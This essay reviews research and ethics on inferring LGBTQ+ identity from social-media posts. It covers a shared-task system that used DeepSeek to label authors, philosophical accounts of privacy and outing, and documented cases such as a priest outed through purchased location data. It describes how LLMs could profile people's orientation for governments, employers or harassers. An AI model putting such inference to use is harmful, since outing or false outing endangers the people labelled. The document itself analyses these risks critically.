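The gate, g, has a separate value between 0 and 1 for each position in the list. Suppose the text encoder gives 0.5 at some position and the user encoder gives −0.5. If g is 0.8, the combined value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.3, so the text encoder has more influence. The system calculates a new g for each post, which in principle lets it rely on the author's profile when the tweet is ambiguous and ignore the profile when the tweet is clear. A final layer uses the combined list to classify the slur as reclaimed or not.

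| Test | System | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development data, average of five runs | Team's own baseline | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Development data, average of five runs | With the user encoder | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Official test | Organisers' baseline, with bios | 0.898 | 0.697 |
| Official test | AIWizards' better run | 0.856 | 0.695 |

The user encoder didn't improve the results. On the development data, the full system scored slightly below a single model that read only the tweet and bio, though the difference wasn't statistically significant in either language (p = 0.28 for Italian and 0.17 for Spanish). The team describe the two as statistically equivalent, which goes a little too far because the development set held only about 160 Italian posts, perhaps 30 of them containing reclaimed slurs. A modest benefit or harm could easily have gone unnoticed. On the official Italian test,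 the system finished about four points behind the organisers' baseline, an ordinary BERT model that received the bio as extra text. That baseline started from a different pretrained model, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of labelling users.

The system wrongly classified several openly hostile Italian tweets as reclaimed, including one that hoped the coronavirus would clear out gay people. The team suggest that the signal from the user encoder may sometimes have outweighed the text, but they couldn't establish the cause.

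### What the proxy label measures

DeepSeek's answers are proxy labels, which stand in for something nobody measured. The paper says the label captures whether the text suggests "in-group affiliation or solidarity" and isn't meant to establish a protected attribute. But although the result is later called an "affiliation signal", the instruction asked DeepSeek whether the user belonged to the LGBT community, and invited it to consider how the person wrote as well as what they said. A straight woman with a rainbow flag in her bio and a gay brother shows solidarity without belonging, so her label should be 1 by the paper's description and 0 by the instruction.

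The label also records a self-disclosure, a statement of support and a guess from writing style as the same digit. Many of the answers may well be correct, since some of the bios stated an identity. The 40% isn't obviously too high, because the organisers had selected posts with words about pride. But without statements from the users themselves, the share of correct answers is unknown.

The user encoder's F1 scores of 0.74 for Italian and 0.78 for Spanish measure how well it agreed with DeepSeek, so they don't fill this gap. If DeepSeek had labelled everyone with a rainbow flag as LGBTQ+, an encoder that learned this rule perfectly would have scored 1.0 while mislabelling every straight ally with a flag. The encoder matched DeepSeek's answer for 75% of the Italian examples and 79% of the Spanish ones, compared with about 60% for always answering 0.

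The label is limited even as a rough guide to reclaimed slurs. The Italian training data contained 207 reclaimed uses and 430 authors labelled 1. Even if those 430 wrote every reclaimed use, only 48% of their posts would be reclaimed uses. The equivalent figure for Spanish is 37%. The team acknowledge that the label and reclaimed use match imperfectly, since an LGBTQ+ person can also use these words descriptively or to criticise someone. They think the mismatch is useful because it encourages the model to learn broader context, but their results don't show this benefit.

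The team discussed privacy, consent, stereotyping and misclassification, used the labels only for training, and published no results about individual users. On the project page for *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, they say the user encoder isn't designed or endorsed for identifying or exposing anyone's LGBTQ+ identity. The code comes with a mock dataset because the organisers haven't publicly released the real one. These safeguards protect the people in this dataset, but the second stage of the method still trains a model to predict from a tweet and a bio whether DeepSeek would call someone LGBT. Someone with other data and other intentions could stop at that stage, with only the team's stated disapproval to discourage them.

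### Testing the argument for using identity

The argument for a system like this is that LGBTQ+ people are more likely than others to use these slurs in a reclaimed way, and that a program can tell from a bio and a tweet who is LGBTQ+, so inferring authors' identities will help it recognise reclaimed uses.

The claim about LGBTQ+ people is plausible as an average, but belonging to the community doesn't determine how someone uses a word. Visconti and Manzi quote an Italian who writes that he is proud to be gay and is offended when people call him any of several slurs. Their system misclassified the tweet because it took the signs of pride as evidence of reclamation. A trans person whom Chance and colleagues interviewed didn't reclaim the best-known anti-gay slur, because they saw it as belonging to cis gay men. Dorn and colleagues' annotators considered whether the author belonged to the specific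 group that the slur targets, but a single LGBTQ+ label like DeepSeek's omits this information, so a lesbian and a trans man count as equally entitled to every word on the list.

It is less clear whether a program can tell which authors are LGBTQ+. Many bios contain nothing relevant, and one team that got poor results from them blamed entries such as "Music lover" and "Madrid". Emojis carry some information, according to Dingeo and Viviani's *DataSummit at MultiPRIDE*, which examined three: a rainbow, the rainbow flag and the trans flag. The most common appeared in the bios of 18.7% of authors who reclaimed a slur and 8.8% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. For an Italian post, that raises the probability of a reclaimed use from 19% to about 33%, so most authors with the emoji would still be using the word in some other way.

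The conclusion also requires the label to add information that the slur classifier doesn't already have, and the AIWizards design is partly circular. The user encoder worked worse with bios alone, so the team let it read the tweet too. If an author writes "we" before a slur, DeepSeek may conclude that the author is LGBT, and the system may then treat this conclusion as a reason to think the slur is reclaimed, even though the text encoder has already read the same "we". In the final training stage, the team also updated the user encoder along with everything else, because freezing it gave worse results. Nobody checked how much of the original signal about authors survived.

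The rest of the competition offers a broader test, since many teams entered similar systems with and without bios. Ferrando and colleagues had expected bios to help, because reclamation depends heavily on who is writing. Scores fell with bios in 15 of the 24 comparable runs (counting the organisers' own baselines) and rose in 9. The median change was a loss of less than 0.01, with a largest gain of about 0.03 and a largest loss of about 0.15. The best Italian score was 0.902 with bios and 0.898 without, while the best Spanish score was 0.738 with bios and 0.778 without.

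Bios may still be useful despite these comparisons. Most teams just attached the bio to the tweet, and a small model with about a thousand training examples may not learn which bios to ignore. The organisers' Italian baseline improved from 0.873 to 0.898 when it received the bios, and an earlier EVALITA competition, on a different problem, had found large benefits from contextual information. A current LLM might also make better use of bios than the small models that dominated MultiPRIDE. Still, labelling people's identities is intrusive enough to need evidence of a benefit, and this competition didn't provide any.

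### Reading a bio without labelling its author

A moderation system can use a bio as context without labelling the person who wrote it. If a user whose bio says "professional lesbian, amateur baker" posts a joke containing a slur for lesbians, the system can assess the bio and joke together and leave the joke up if it judges it harmless. The output is a decision about the post. A system that first labels the account "LGBTQ+: 1" also produces a claim about the user, which someone can store, sort by or use for another purpose.

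Visconti and Manzi considered predicting whether users belonged to the community but decided against it. They argued that membership is subjective and hard to determine automatically, and that modelling it without true labels could introduce bias. They gave their system the bio only as additional text, and its score dropped from 0.890 to 0.816, mainly because it missed more of the reclaimed uses. AIWizards' labels didn't produce a measurable gain either, so there is no evidence here that a platform would lose accuracy by refusing to label people.

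The distinction isn't absolute, because a model that reads bios to judge slurs may well learn an internal signal for "probably gay", which a researcher with a probe might be able to extract. That would still take skill and a deliberate decision, whereas anyone with access can read labels stored as ones and zeros. Reading bios can also hurt people directly. One person told Chance and colleagues that Facebook had removed their Marketplace account because their bio contained the word "trans".

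Both approaches also favour people who are open about their identity. A system that looks for hints in bios will give a gay man's reclaimed slurs less protection if he isn't out than if he has a rainbow flag in his bio. Someone who wants to post abuse can add the flag in seconds. Chance and colleagues explicitly oppose predicting authors' identities to improve hate speech detection, arguing that it "supports surveillance infrastructure".

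The post itself sometimes contains enough evidence to show that a slur is reclaimed. Dingeo and Viviani found that first-person pronouns dominated more often in reclaimed uses than in other posts, and a slur after "us" usually suggests that the writer is including themselves. Models sometimes miss this evidence. When Dorn and colleagues looked only at posts whose wording clearly implied an author from the targeted group, GPT-3.5's scores imply that it flagged more than half of them, although the annotators considered only about 3% harmful. Models that interpreted such posts better would protect many users without any profile data.

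For posts that remain ambiguous, Chance and Chang suggest human review, with the affected communities helping to write the policy. Reviewers won't always agree. When Chance and colleagues asked LGBTQIA+ annotators what kind of reclamation, if any, they saw in posts containing the anti-gay slur, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.07. But a reviewer can leave a doubtful post up, and a user who appeals can explain what they meant and decide how much to reveal about themselves.

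## Outing, false outing and the privacy of inferred facts

Outing means revealing a person's sexual orientation or gender identity without their consent. The person revealing it may have read it in an old post, heard it from a friend or guessed correctly. False outing means presenting someone as LGBTQ+ when they aren't, or giving them the wrong LGBTQ+ identity, as when someone tells a bisexual woman's husband that she is a lesbian.

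Guessing a secret from someone's public posts is harder to fault than passing on a secret told by a friend, because it breaks no confidence. In 2014 Samaritans, a British and Irish suicide-prevention charity, launched Radar, an app that scanned the tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress. Samaritans neither told nor asked the people whose tweets it scanned. It said the tweets were public, "so user privacy is not an issue". As Rumbold and Wilson (2018) recount in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, a petition against the app appeared within days, and Samaritans withdrew it for good nine days after the launch.

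### Three accounts of privacy

The most familiar account treats privacy as control. Charles Fried defined it as "the control we have over information about ourselves", quoted by Shmatikov in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. Rumbold and Wilson use a more modest version by the philosopher Andrei Marmor, in which people have an interest in a reasonable measure of control over how they present themselves, including showing different sides of themselves to different people. The interest is limited to reasonable control because nobody can, or should, fully determine how others see them. On this account, outing is wrong because it takes away a person's choice of whom to tell.

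Nissenbaum (2010), in *Privacy in Context*, argues that privacy is a right to the appropriate flow of information, not a right to control it or keep others from it. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) calls this standard contextual integrity and applies it to gathering information as well as passing it on. What counts as appropriate depends on the kind of information, who sends it to whom, whom it is about, and the terms on which they share it. For example, if a patient mentions his husband to his doctor, the doctor may tell a colleague who is also treating the patient, but not the patient's employer. A fact can therefore be private with respect to one person even if hundreds of others know it.

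Mühlhoff (2021), in *Predictive privacy*, starts from the data of other people. Someone's predictive privacy is violated, by this definition, when three conditions hold:

- Someone predicts sensitive information about them against their will or without their knowledge.
- The prediction relies on data about many other people.
- It leads to decisions that affect anyone's wellbeing or freedom.

In a second article, *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2023) relaxes the last condition, so that the potential for unequal treatment is enough. The article uses sexual orientation as an example. Even if only a small percentage of Facebook's more than two billion users state their orientation, the company has millions of examples to train a model on, and it could apply that model to everyone who left the field blank. Withholding one's orientation is then poor protection, because other users' disclosures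 make it predictable.

An LLM's guess from indirect cues fits this definition well because the model learned its associations from other people's writing. But if the model finds an old comment in which a man mentions his boyfriend, the inference depends very little on other people's data, so the definition barely applies.

### The argument that a guess can violate privacy

Rumbold and Wilson's argument, applied to sexual orientation, goes roughly like this:

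1. People have a right to a reasonable measure of control over who knows their orientation.
2. They lose this right only if they waive it, and waiving a right takes an intentional act.
3. Someone who posts about their weekend intends to publish the post, but not necessarily everything that a reader could work out from it.
4. So they can still have the right even if their posts make their orientation inferable.
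5. Other people therefore have a duty not to work it out or pass it on, if they have reason to think the person wants it kept private.
6. Anyone who does so anyway infringes that person's right to privacy.

"Infringe" is deliberately weaker than "violate". A detective may infringe a suspect's privacy and still be justified, because catching a murderer matters more.

The objection that the posts were already public challenges the second premise. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that people can waive this right by accident, for example by absent-mindedly leaving a picture where a visitor could hardly avoid seeing it. Rumbold and Wilson reply that someone who leaves the keys in their car hasn't given up the car. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, answers that on some theories consent is an act of communication, and people can communicate things they didn't intend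 to. Even if that is true, a man who posts about his garden hasn't communicated anything about his orientation, intentionally or not, so it's hard to see how he consented to a guess about it.

Mainz's main argument is stronger. It defends an "Inference Principle", which holds that someone who obtained information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one example, Jones tells his neighbour Tim all about his pickup truck. Tim has trained a model on public data and found that owners of this type of truck tend to vote Republican, so he infers that Jones probably does too. Mainz argues that Tim didn't violate Jones's right to privacy, because Jones volunteered the information about the truck, the data were public and Tim reasoned correctly.

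One possible answer is that the posts were wrongly obtained. The principle doesn't protect inferences from a hacked account, and Nissenbaum could say that collecting a thousand of someone's posts already breaches the norms under which they wrote them. Another problem is that Mainz relies partly on the idea that people who waive privacy over some information waive it over whatever that information entails. This is plausible for another of the examples, a man who says he is on dialysis and so reveals that his kidneys don't work, but a fondness for musicals doesn't entail that a man is gay. Mainz says it makes no difference whether an inference is deductive, but the waiver would then have to cover anything a post makes slightly more likely.

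### Four guesses

Ben is gay and hasn't told anyone at work. A colleague gives his posts to a chatbot, gets the right answer and keeps it to himself. Thomson thought that knowing something about a person can't in itself violate their privacy, and by Mainz's principle the colleague did nothing wrong. Rumbold and Wilson accept the opposite conclusion, even for Sherlock Holmes. In their view, Holmes infringes a woman's privacy if he makes an effort to deduce her illness from the stories she tells at a party, knowing that she wants to hide it. Mühlhoff's 2021 article leaves such cases open. The 2023 definition would cover Ben if the guess could lead to unequal treatment, for example because the colleague might later decide on his promotion.

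Thomson's point is not decisive, because the colleague didn't just know something but set out to discover it. Munch builds on this difference in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, and argues that privacy depends on what others know, while the right to privacy protects people against certain kinds of inquiry, whether or not they succeed.

If the colleague guesses correctly and tells Ben's parents, this is outing, and it is wrong by both Marmor's standard and Nissenbaum's. Rumbold and Wilson allow that it can be right to tell your family that your sister has lost her job, if they would then support her, and someone might out Ben with equally good intentions. But they would risk a bad reaction from his parents, and Ben, who knows his parents better, has so far decided against telling them. Mainz's principle covers inferring rather than telling. However, if Ben waived his privacy over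 everything his posts imply, the colleague didn't violate it by telling his parents either, and Mainz would need another explanation of why telling them was wrong.

A program might label Carl, who is straight, as gay, and his manager might act on that guess by promoting someone else. The wrong guess reveals nothing about Carl, so if privacy consists in others not knowing facts about you, he still has his. Mainz finds it strange to think that a false belief could violate someone's privacy.

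Munch replies with the case of Shoshana, who reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs. Linda has lost no privacy, yet Shoshana has still violated her right to it. The example convincingly shows that a mistaken conclusion doesn't excuse an improper inquiry, but because a diary is already private, it leaves open whether analysing public posts is improper. *Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy* rejects Munch's account altogether, arguing that the distinction between losing something and having one's right to it violated isn't unique to privacy.

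Mühlhoff's definition covers Carl most directly, since it doesn't require the prediction to be accurate. But the simplest description of the wrong is probably that the manager discriminated against him, which doesn't depend on a theory of privacy. Privacy matters again if Carl tries to correct the record, because he may have to discuss his love life with his employer.

Sam is sixteen, has begun to wonder whether she might be a lesbian and has told nobody. A program labels her a lesbian. The label could be right about her attraction, since she may already be attracted to girls, but she has not yet settled on an identity for it to match.

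Rumbold and Wilson discuss people with mixed intentions, such as someone who leaves a diary about suicidal thoughts lying around, half hoping that a relative will read it. They concede that other people's duties are then unclear. Sam's case is harder because she hasn't settled what her orientation is or whether to share it. Mühlhoff's idea of a "prediction gap" applies here. A model might give a 50% probability to straight, 30% to bisexual and 20% to lesbian, but a system that has to act on the result picks one of these and treats the person accordingly. Mühlhoff also mentions retailers' models that could identify pregnant customers before they knew themselves. A pregnancy test can confirm or refute that prediction, but no test can establish how Sam will come to describe herself. If the label reaches her family or school, she may have to explain it before she knows whether it fits.

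### What a model adds to ordinary guessing

People guess about each other all the time, and it would be absurd to call all of it wrong. Mainz raises this objection against Rumbold and Wilson, asking whether Tim, who knows he can't help drawing conclusions from trucks, must look away when Jones drives home or cover his ears when Jones talks about his truck. Rumbold and Wilson reply that a duty lapses when someone can't help breaking it. For example, if a friend claims to have spent the summer training as a chef and then serves a bad coq au vin, you can't help concluding that the claim is false. Even if this answers Mainz, it doesn't excuse someone who uses an LLM, because pasting 800 of a stranger's comments into a chatbot is deliberate.

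A program can also give the guesser more evidence. Rumbold and Wilson describe Creepy, a program that downloaded all of a person's public photos or tweets and extracted the location from each. Together, the locations can show where someone lives and spends their evenings. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* points out that some of the evidence may also come from other people. For example, a man can't delete a photo of him and his boyfriend that a friend posted.

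A system like AutoProfiler can also cheaply profile thousands of strangers and store its guesses, whereas a nosy neighbour has to be interested in you, has a limited memory and can gossip to only so many people. You may find out what the neighbour is saying and deny it, but *From Defense to Advocacy* (2026) notes that people often can't anticipate, observe or contest the inferences organisations draw about them.

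Privacy is still worth protecting. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) uses "privacy nihilism" for the view that AI can infer "everything from everything", so giving sensitive data special protection no longer makes sense. For sexual orientation, that premise is unproven at best, given how badly GPT-3.5 did on the OkCupid essays.

The people most at risk are probably those who are out in one setting but not in another. People who are out to nobody have usually left less for a model to find, and a correct guess does less harm to those who are out to everybody. A man who jokes about his boyfriend on a gaming forum but lets his parents think he is single has left clear evidence of something he hides from them. OpenGlobalRights, which publishes commentary on human rights, notes that LGBTQ communities have long relied on their own vocabulary and signals. These signals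 protect people only while outsiders can't read them, and an LLM can explain many of them to anyone who asks.

The theories also differ about this man. He intentionally told a forum full of strangers, so on a strict reading of Rumbold and Wilson he has waived his right, and someone who forwards the joke to his parents doesn't infringe it. That is hard to reconcile with Marmor's point about showing different sides of oneself to different people. Nissenbaum's account fits the case better, because the norms of a gaming forum needn't allow members to report to each other's parents. But Rumbold and Wilson also say that a reasonable person should consider the norms of minorities the poster may belong to, so a straight reader who would never hide a relationship from his parents should still realise that a gay man might.

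### What can happen to people who are outed

Research on LGBTQ+ young people gives some idea of the danger of outing, although most of it concerns what happened when they told their families themselves, or how much support they had at home. *The Worst Part Was Coming Back Home and Feeling Like Crying*, a paper on students in Portuguese schools, summarises American studies of lesbian, gay and bisexual youth. About a third had received a positive reaction from their parents, a third had received a negative one, and the remaining third still hadn't told one or both parents by their late teens or early twenties. Negative reactions were typically denial, silence or distance, but some parents were verbally or physically abusive. Parents tended to become slightly more accepting with time.

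These figures may understate the risk of outing because young people who choose when to come out can start with the parent they expect to take it well, and those who did not come out may have had good reasons not to.

Family rejection goes with worse mental health:

- *Prevalence, severity and risk factors for mental disorders*, a review of earlier reviews, cites four studies that linked rejection to both depression and anxiety.
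- In *Social support in schools and related outcomes for LGBTQ youth*, a scoping review of 94 articles, young people with little support from their caregivers were more distressed, and some of the articles linked a lack of support to running away from home.
- *An Integrated Conceptual Model to Understand Suicidality among Queer Youth* lists parental rejection among the things that can raise the risk of suicide, and a close relationship with parents among those that lower it.

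Many of these findings are correlations, and depression can also strain a family. Studies that follow people over time are more informative, but their results are mixed. *Mediators of the Disparities in Depression Between Sexual Minority and Heterosexual Individuals* describes a large study of this kind, in which parental rejection helped explain the higher rate of depression among sexual minority girls, but not among boys.

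Being known to be LGBTQ+ doesn't seem to be harmful in itself. *Protective Factors for LGBTI+ Youth Wellbeing* cites a 2018 review of 35 studies and other records on people aged 15 to 24, which found that those who were more open about their identity tended to be less depressed. But people with accepting families probably find it easier to be open, so the finding doesn't mean that outing someone would help them.

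None of these findings isolates the effect of being outed by somebody else, and none covers adults at work. They can't show how often outing leads to job loss or to violence outside the home. They are even less direct evidence about false outing, although a parent who rejects a child for being gay is reacting to a belief and would presumably react the same way if it were false.

### How well people can tell what they reveal

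The experiment in *Beyond PII* tested whether people can keep something private by writing more carefully. One might still argue that they should, since they know others can draw conclusions from their posts. In June and July 2025, 240 American adults each read four short texts from SynthPAI, the collection of invented comments, and rated how likely it was that an LLM could infer each of eight characteristics. Only one characteristic could be inferred from each text, but the participants didn't know that.

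The participants identified the right characteristic 48% of the time. Random answers would have been right 40% of the time, because two of the five points on the rating scale counted as a yes. Participants recognised more than 60% of the texts that revealed location or relationship status, but 21% of those that revealed occupation. 8% of participants were right about all four texts, and 14% were wrong about all four. Frequent chatbot users did no better than other participants.

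Some of the answers scored as correct are doubtful. One text reads "Finally mastered sorting laundry correctly!", and the characteristic to be inferred was that the writer is single. A participant could reasonably see no evidence of that, but the scoring counted this as a miss. The 48% therefore partly measures how well people anticipate a model's stereotypes. This matters for false outing because people who want to avoid it have to foresee bad inferences as well as good ones.

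The researchers then revealed the characteristic and asked participants to rewrite the text so that an LLM could no longer infer it. This worked 28% of the time. Given the same task, ChatGPT succeeded with 50% of the texts. Rescriber, a tool designed to remove explicit personal details, succeeded with 24% when it replaced the details with placeholders and 12% when it made them vaguer. Rescriber's figures include only texts in which it found something to change.

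To see why some rewrites worked, the researchers examined 124 of them, many of which used more than one strategy:

| Strategy | Share of rewrites that used it | Share of those that blocked the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 37% |
| Leaving something out | 33% | 63% |
| Making a detail more general | 19% | 67% |
| Adding ambiguity | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant information | 10% | 58% |

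The researchers aimed for equal numbers of successes and failures, so these success rates are higher than the overall 28% and are useful only for comparing the strategies. The rates for the less common strategies are also based on very few cases (about 14 rewrites for ambiguity). Still, paraphrasing was clearly a poor choice because it usually left the cue in place. Vaguer wording can also fail. When Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member", the model still concluded that the writer was probably married. A gay man who changes "my boyfriend" to "my partner" may have a similar problem.

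The eight characteristics did not include sexual orientation or gender identity. The participants had an easier task than most people who want to hide something, because they edited one short text and knew exactly what to conceal. Someone with ten years of posts has to find the cues first. But the participants were paid volunteers working on invented comments, and a person who has spent years hiding their orientation may be much better at noticing what gives it away.

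## Who could use such guesses, and what has been documented

The evidence on who guesses people's sexual orientation or gender identity falls into three grades. The first is documented LLM use, where someone gave posts or profiles to an LLM and published details show what it guessed. The second is documented use of other methods, such as phone searches, keyword filters and purchased location data. The third is plausible use, where someone has a motive and the means but nobody has shown that they did it.

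The well-documented LLM uses are all research, such as the OkCupid test and the use of DeepSeek to label people whose posts contained slurs. This is only weak evidence that nobody else does it, because someone who pastes a neighbour's posts into a chatbot leaves little for a journalist to find. *Build for Everyone*, a report by the American LGBTQ advocacy organisation GLAAD, warns that current models can guess a user's orientation or gender identity from behaviour and "proxy data". Models can produce such guesses, but GPT-3.5's results on OkCupid are a reason to doubt their accuracy.

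### Governments

In a country that punishes gay sex, the police could use a list of men who are probably gay to choose whom to watch, arrest or blackmail. Stewart (2026), in *Homosexuality is now illegal in 65 nations; total once was 90*, counted 65 countries with such laws on 18 November 2026, including Indonesia, where they apply only in some regions. The number had fallen from more than 90 at the start of the century to 63, then rose because Mali and Burkina Faso criminalised homosexuality in 2025 and Niger did so in June 2026. On 10 November, the Privy Council in London, the highest appeal court for several former British colonies, ruled against Trinidad and Tobago's law.

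*Pride Month* (2026), by the international LGBTI federation ILGA World, also gives a total of 65, but as of May. Adding Niger and removing Trinidad and Tobago would leave that total unchanged.

A change in the law can make old posts incriminating. A man in Niger could mention his boyfriend online in 2024 without admitting to a crime, but the law has since changed and the police can still read the post. They could use an LLM to search years of such posts with little effort, which makes this one of the more worrying plausible uses.

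The laws in ILGA World's count punish sexual acts, and a guess about someone's identity can't prove that any took place. Police could still use the guess to choose targets, for example to decide whose phone to search. A 2023 Human Rights Watch investigation of digital targeting in the Middle East and North Africa documented more direct methods than LLM inference. Officers posed as users on Grindr and Facebook to entrap LGBT people, and searched the phones of those they arrested for photos and chats. These methods yield much stronger evidence than a model's guess based on someone's posts. An LLM could also help officers get through a seized phone's messages faster.

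Some governments punish speech about LGBTQ+ people, whoever the speaker is. ILGA World reports that Kazakhstan and Belarus have banned sharing information about "non-traditional sexual orientations". Russia has declared the LGBTI movement an extremist organisation, and its authorities have raided clubs dozens of times. In 2023 a centre run by Roskomnadzor, Russia's media regulator, launched Oculus, a system that scans online images and videos for banned material, including what the state calls LGBT propaganda.

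Oculus searches for content regardless of the author's orientation, and a straight ally's post can break the law as easily as a gay man's. An LLM would be much better suited to this task than to guessing orientation, because support is usually stated in the text. Governments can also find openly LGBTQ+ groups without any inference. Türkiye blocked LGBTQ+ websites and social media accounts in September 2026 and targeted 162 people in raids, according to Stewart's *Turkey* (2026).

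Border screening is a different kind of monitoring. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department would use AI to review foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas. A month earlier, the Guardian had reported on a department cable that told officials to refuse visas to trans athletes coming to compete, and to permanently ban applicants whom they judged to have misrepresented their birth sex. Neither report described software searching posts for gender identity, but an official could connect the two policies by using an LLM to compare the sex on an application with how the applicant writes about themselves online. ILGA World also notes a Supreme Court decision under which new US passports must show the holder's sex assigned at birth. A border official could learn that an American with such a passport is trans by comparing the document with the person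 holding it.

### The priest and the purchased location data

In the most fully documented private case, The Pillar, a Catholic news site, reported in July 2021 that Monsignor Jeffrey Burrill had regularly used Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay and bisexual men. The case involved neither social media posts nor an LLM. Burrill, general secretary of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, resigned after The Pillar contacted the conference about its findings but before the site published them.

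The evidence came from the advertising industry. Apps pass information about a user's phone to ad exchanges, where advertisers bid to show that user an advert. Data brokers collect and sell some of this information. As The Pillar's *Pillar Investigates* (2021) explains, the records contain no names, but they identify each phone by a number and show when and where a particular app was used on it. The Pillar had records from two 26-week periods between 2018 and 2020.

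One phone kept appearing at the conference's headquarters and staff residence, and at meetings that Burrill attended. It had also been at his family's lake house and at an apartment in his home town where he was a listed resident. Few other people could have been to all these places, so The Pillar concluded that the phone was his. The same records showed that the phone had been to other places, including gay bars.

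The Pillar had strong grounds for identifying the phone's owner, and using Grindr is good evidence that a man is attracted to men. But The Pillar also accused Burrill of "serial sexual misconduct". Boorstein and Kelly (2023), reporting for The Washington Post, point out that such data show only when and where someone activated an app, so they can't prove that any conversation or meeting took place. The Pillar said that a consulting firm it had hired authenticated the data. Grindr said it had asked several times to see the data and never received any.

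Boorstein and Kelly traced a larger project to Catholic Laity and Clergy for Renewal, a Denver nonprofit that opened in 2019. In a recording they heard, its president, Jayd Henricks, said the spending was $4 million or more. The group had data from 2018 to 2021 on four gay dating apps and on OkCupid, which also has many straight users, so using it is weak evidence of orientation. The group looked, for example, for phones that spent several nights at a rectory or were used for a dating app in a seminary for days in a row. Henricks then took the results to bishops, who knew where their priests and seminarians lived and could help identify the phones' owners.

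Henricks wrote that the work was about harmful behaviour, not about whether priests were straight or gay. People familiar with the project told the reporters that it focused on gay priests and that some of the men behind it had been involved in outing Burrill. Burrill's lawsuit against Grindr alleges that the nonprofit gave The Pillar its information. Henricks denies this in The Washington Post's *A priest sues Grindr after he was outed, his lawsuit says*.

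After an extended leave, Burrill became the administrator of a parish in Wisconsin. In April 2025 a Los Angeles judge ruled that an arbitrator, not a jury, must hear his claims against Grindr, because he had accepted its terms of service. According to *Catholic priest ordered to arbitrate claims against gay dating app Grindr* (2025), he says the episode ended his hope of becoming a bishop.

An LLM might well have found nothing in Burrill's public posts. The location data exposed him because they recorded his phone's activity, whether or not he ever wrote about his private life.

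### Employers, advertisers and people close to the target

The people behind the Denver project also offered such information to those who control others' careers. They approached more than a dozen bishops, and one person familiar with the project told Boorstein and Kelly that priests might miss promotions or retire early without learning why. It isn't known whether anyone besides Burrill lost a post because of the data.

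An employer who wanted to avoid hiring LGBTQ+ people could already look up applicants' public profiles, but only had time to do this for finalists. An LLM would let a manager screen every applicant's posts. The manager could then reject some applicants without recording the reason. This use is plausible, and a rejected applicant would find it very hard to detect.

Advertisers mainly want customers, and GLAAD cites an estimate of $4.7 trillion for the global buying power of LGBTQ people. An advertiser can reach many gay men without guessing, by buying space in a gay dating app. An LLM could extend the targeting to people who don't use such apps by guessing from what they post or tell a chatbot. Showing an advert for a gay cruise to a straight man costs almost nothing, so the advertiser has little reason to insist on accuracy.

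The larger danger is that others may later obtain the data. Burrill's accusers could get his location because companies had collected it to sell adverts. Grindr has since been fined 65 million Norwegian kroner for sharing data, and an appeal court upheld the fine, according to the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Grindr loses appeal* (2025). In 2026 it also agreed to a £26 million settlement in Britain, which PPC Land reported in *Grindr pays 26m to settle UK claim over alleged HIV data sharing*. If advertisers used an LLM to compile a list of probable gay customers, the list could reach other buyers in the same way.

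Families and harassers usually start with a particular person in mind. A parent may know the child's accounts and friends, and may be able to pick up an unlocked phone. Boorstein and Kelly quote Justin Sherman, a data privacy researcher at Duke University, as saying that domestic abusers have also obtained commercial data about their victims. An LLM can read ten years of comments in minutes and explain slang that a parent wouldn't understand. It can also give a harasser a fluent argument, with quotations, that someone is gay, which other people may find convincing even if the quotations prove nothing.

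### The users who felt that TikTok knew first

Social media platforms benefit from working out what interests their users, because a well-chosen feed keeps people watching. They can also see how long someone pauses on a video, which outsiders can't. A 2026 study in *Gender, Place & Culture*, led by Justin Ellis, found that some LGBTQ+ people believed TikTok's recommendation system had detected their identity before they recognised it themselves.

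The researchers interviewed 20 LGBTQ+ adults aged 18 to 60 from two Australian cities. Participants said TikTok quickly filled their feeds with LGBTQ+ videos after they liked a few, followed someone or lingered on a post. The University of Newcastle's *‘Outed’ by the algorithm* (2026) quotes Ellis saying that several participants felt the algorithm "knew" they were queer before they did. Some found this validating, while others found it frightening, particularly on a bus or in a café where strangers could see the screen.

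The study calls this "algorithmic outing". It becomes outing in the usual sense only when another person sees the videos on the user's screen and draws a conclusion. To reduce this risk, participants used privacy settings, kept several accounts or browsed without posting. They also suggested tools for leaving sensitive content quickly.

The Advocate's *The first one to know you're gay?* (2026) describes a 25-year-old lesbian who explored her identity through a TikTok profile without her name, where she watched videos but didn't post. Someone using an LLM would have found no posts to analyze there, but TikTok still had a record of what she watched.

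The interviews weren't designed to test TikTok's accuracy. A recruitment notice that appears to be for the same project, the University of Newcastle's *LGBTQIA+ engagement with ‘hybrid spaces’ in the Hunter* (2023), invited people to discuss the risks and benefits of places where online and offline life overlap. Everyone interviewed was LGBTQ+, so the study can't show how often TikTok wrongly fills straight people's feeds with LGBTQ+ videos. Hindsight may also have affected the interviewees' accounts, because people who have come out probably remember videos that matched their identity more readily than unrelated ones.

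Interviews also cannot show whether TikTok ever classified these users by orientation. A recommendation system can learn, without storing the word "lesbian" anywhere, that people who watched one video tend to enjoy another. Heggestad argues in *Coming Out through Algorithms* that popular stories of this kind emphasise the technology and leave out much else that contributes to the experience. The interviews are good evidence of how some people experience recommendations, but weak evidence that TikTok guesses their orientation.

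A platform could use an LLM to combine a user's viewing history with their posts and messages and produce a readable label. This might improve recommendations only slightly, since the platform already records which videos people finish. But an employee, a hacker or a government could easily misuse the label.

### Why errors don't protect people

It is tempting to think that nobody will rely on a system that is usually wrong. But whether a guess is worth using depends on what its errors cost the person using it. Suppose a correct flag is worth g to that person and a wrong one costs them c. If p is the precision, acting on the flags pays on average when

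p × g > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (g + c)

If whoever uses the guesses loses as much from a wrong flag as they gain from a correct one (c = g), precision has to exceed 50% for flagging to benefit them. If they lose only a hundredth as much, 1% is enough. The formula leaves out the harm to the person wrongly flagged, unless a court or public anger makes the user bear a loss for it.

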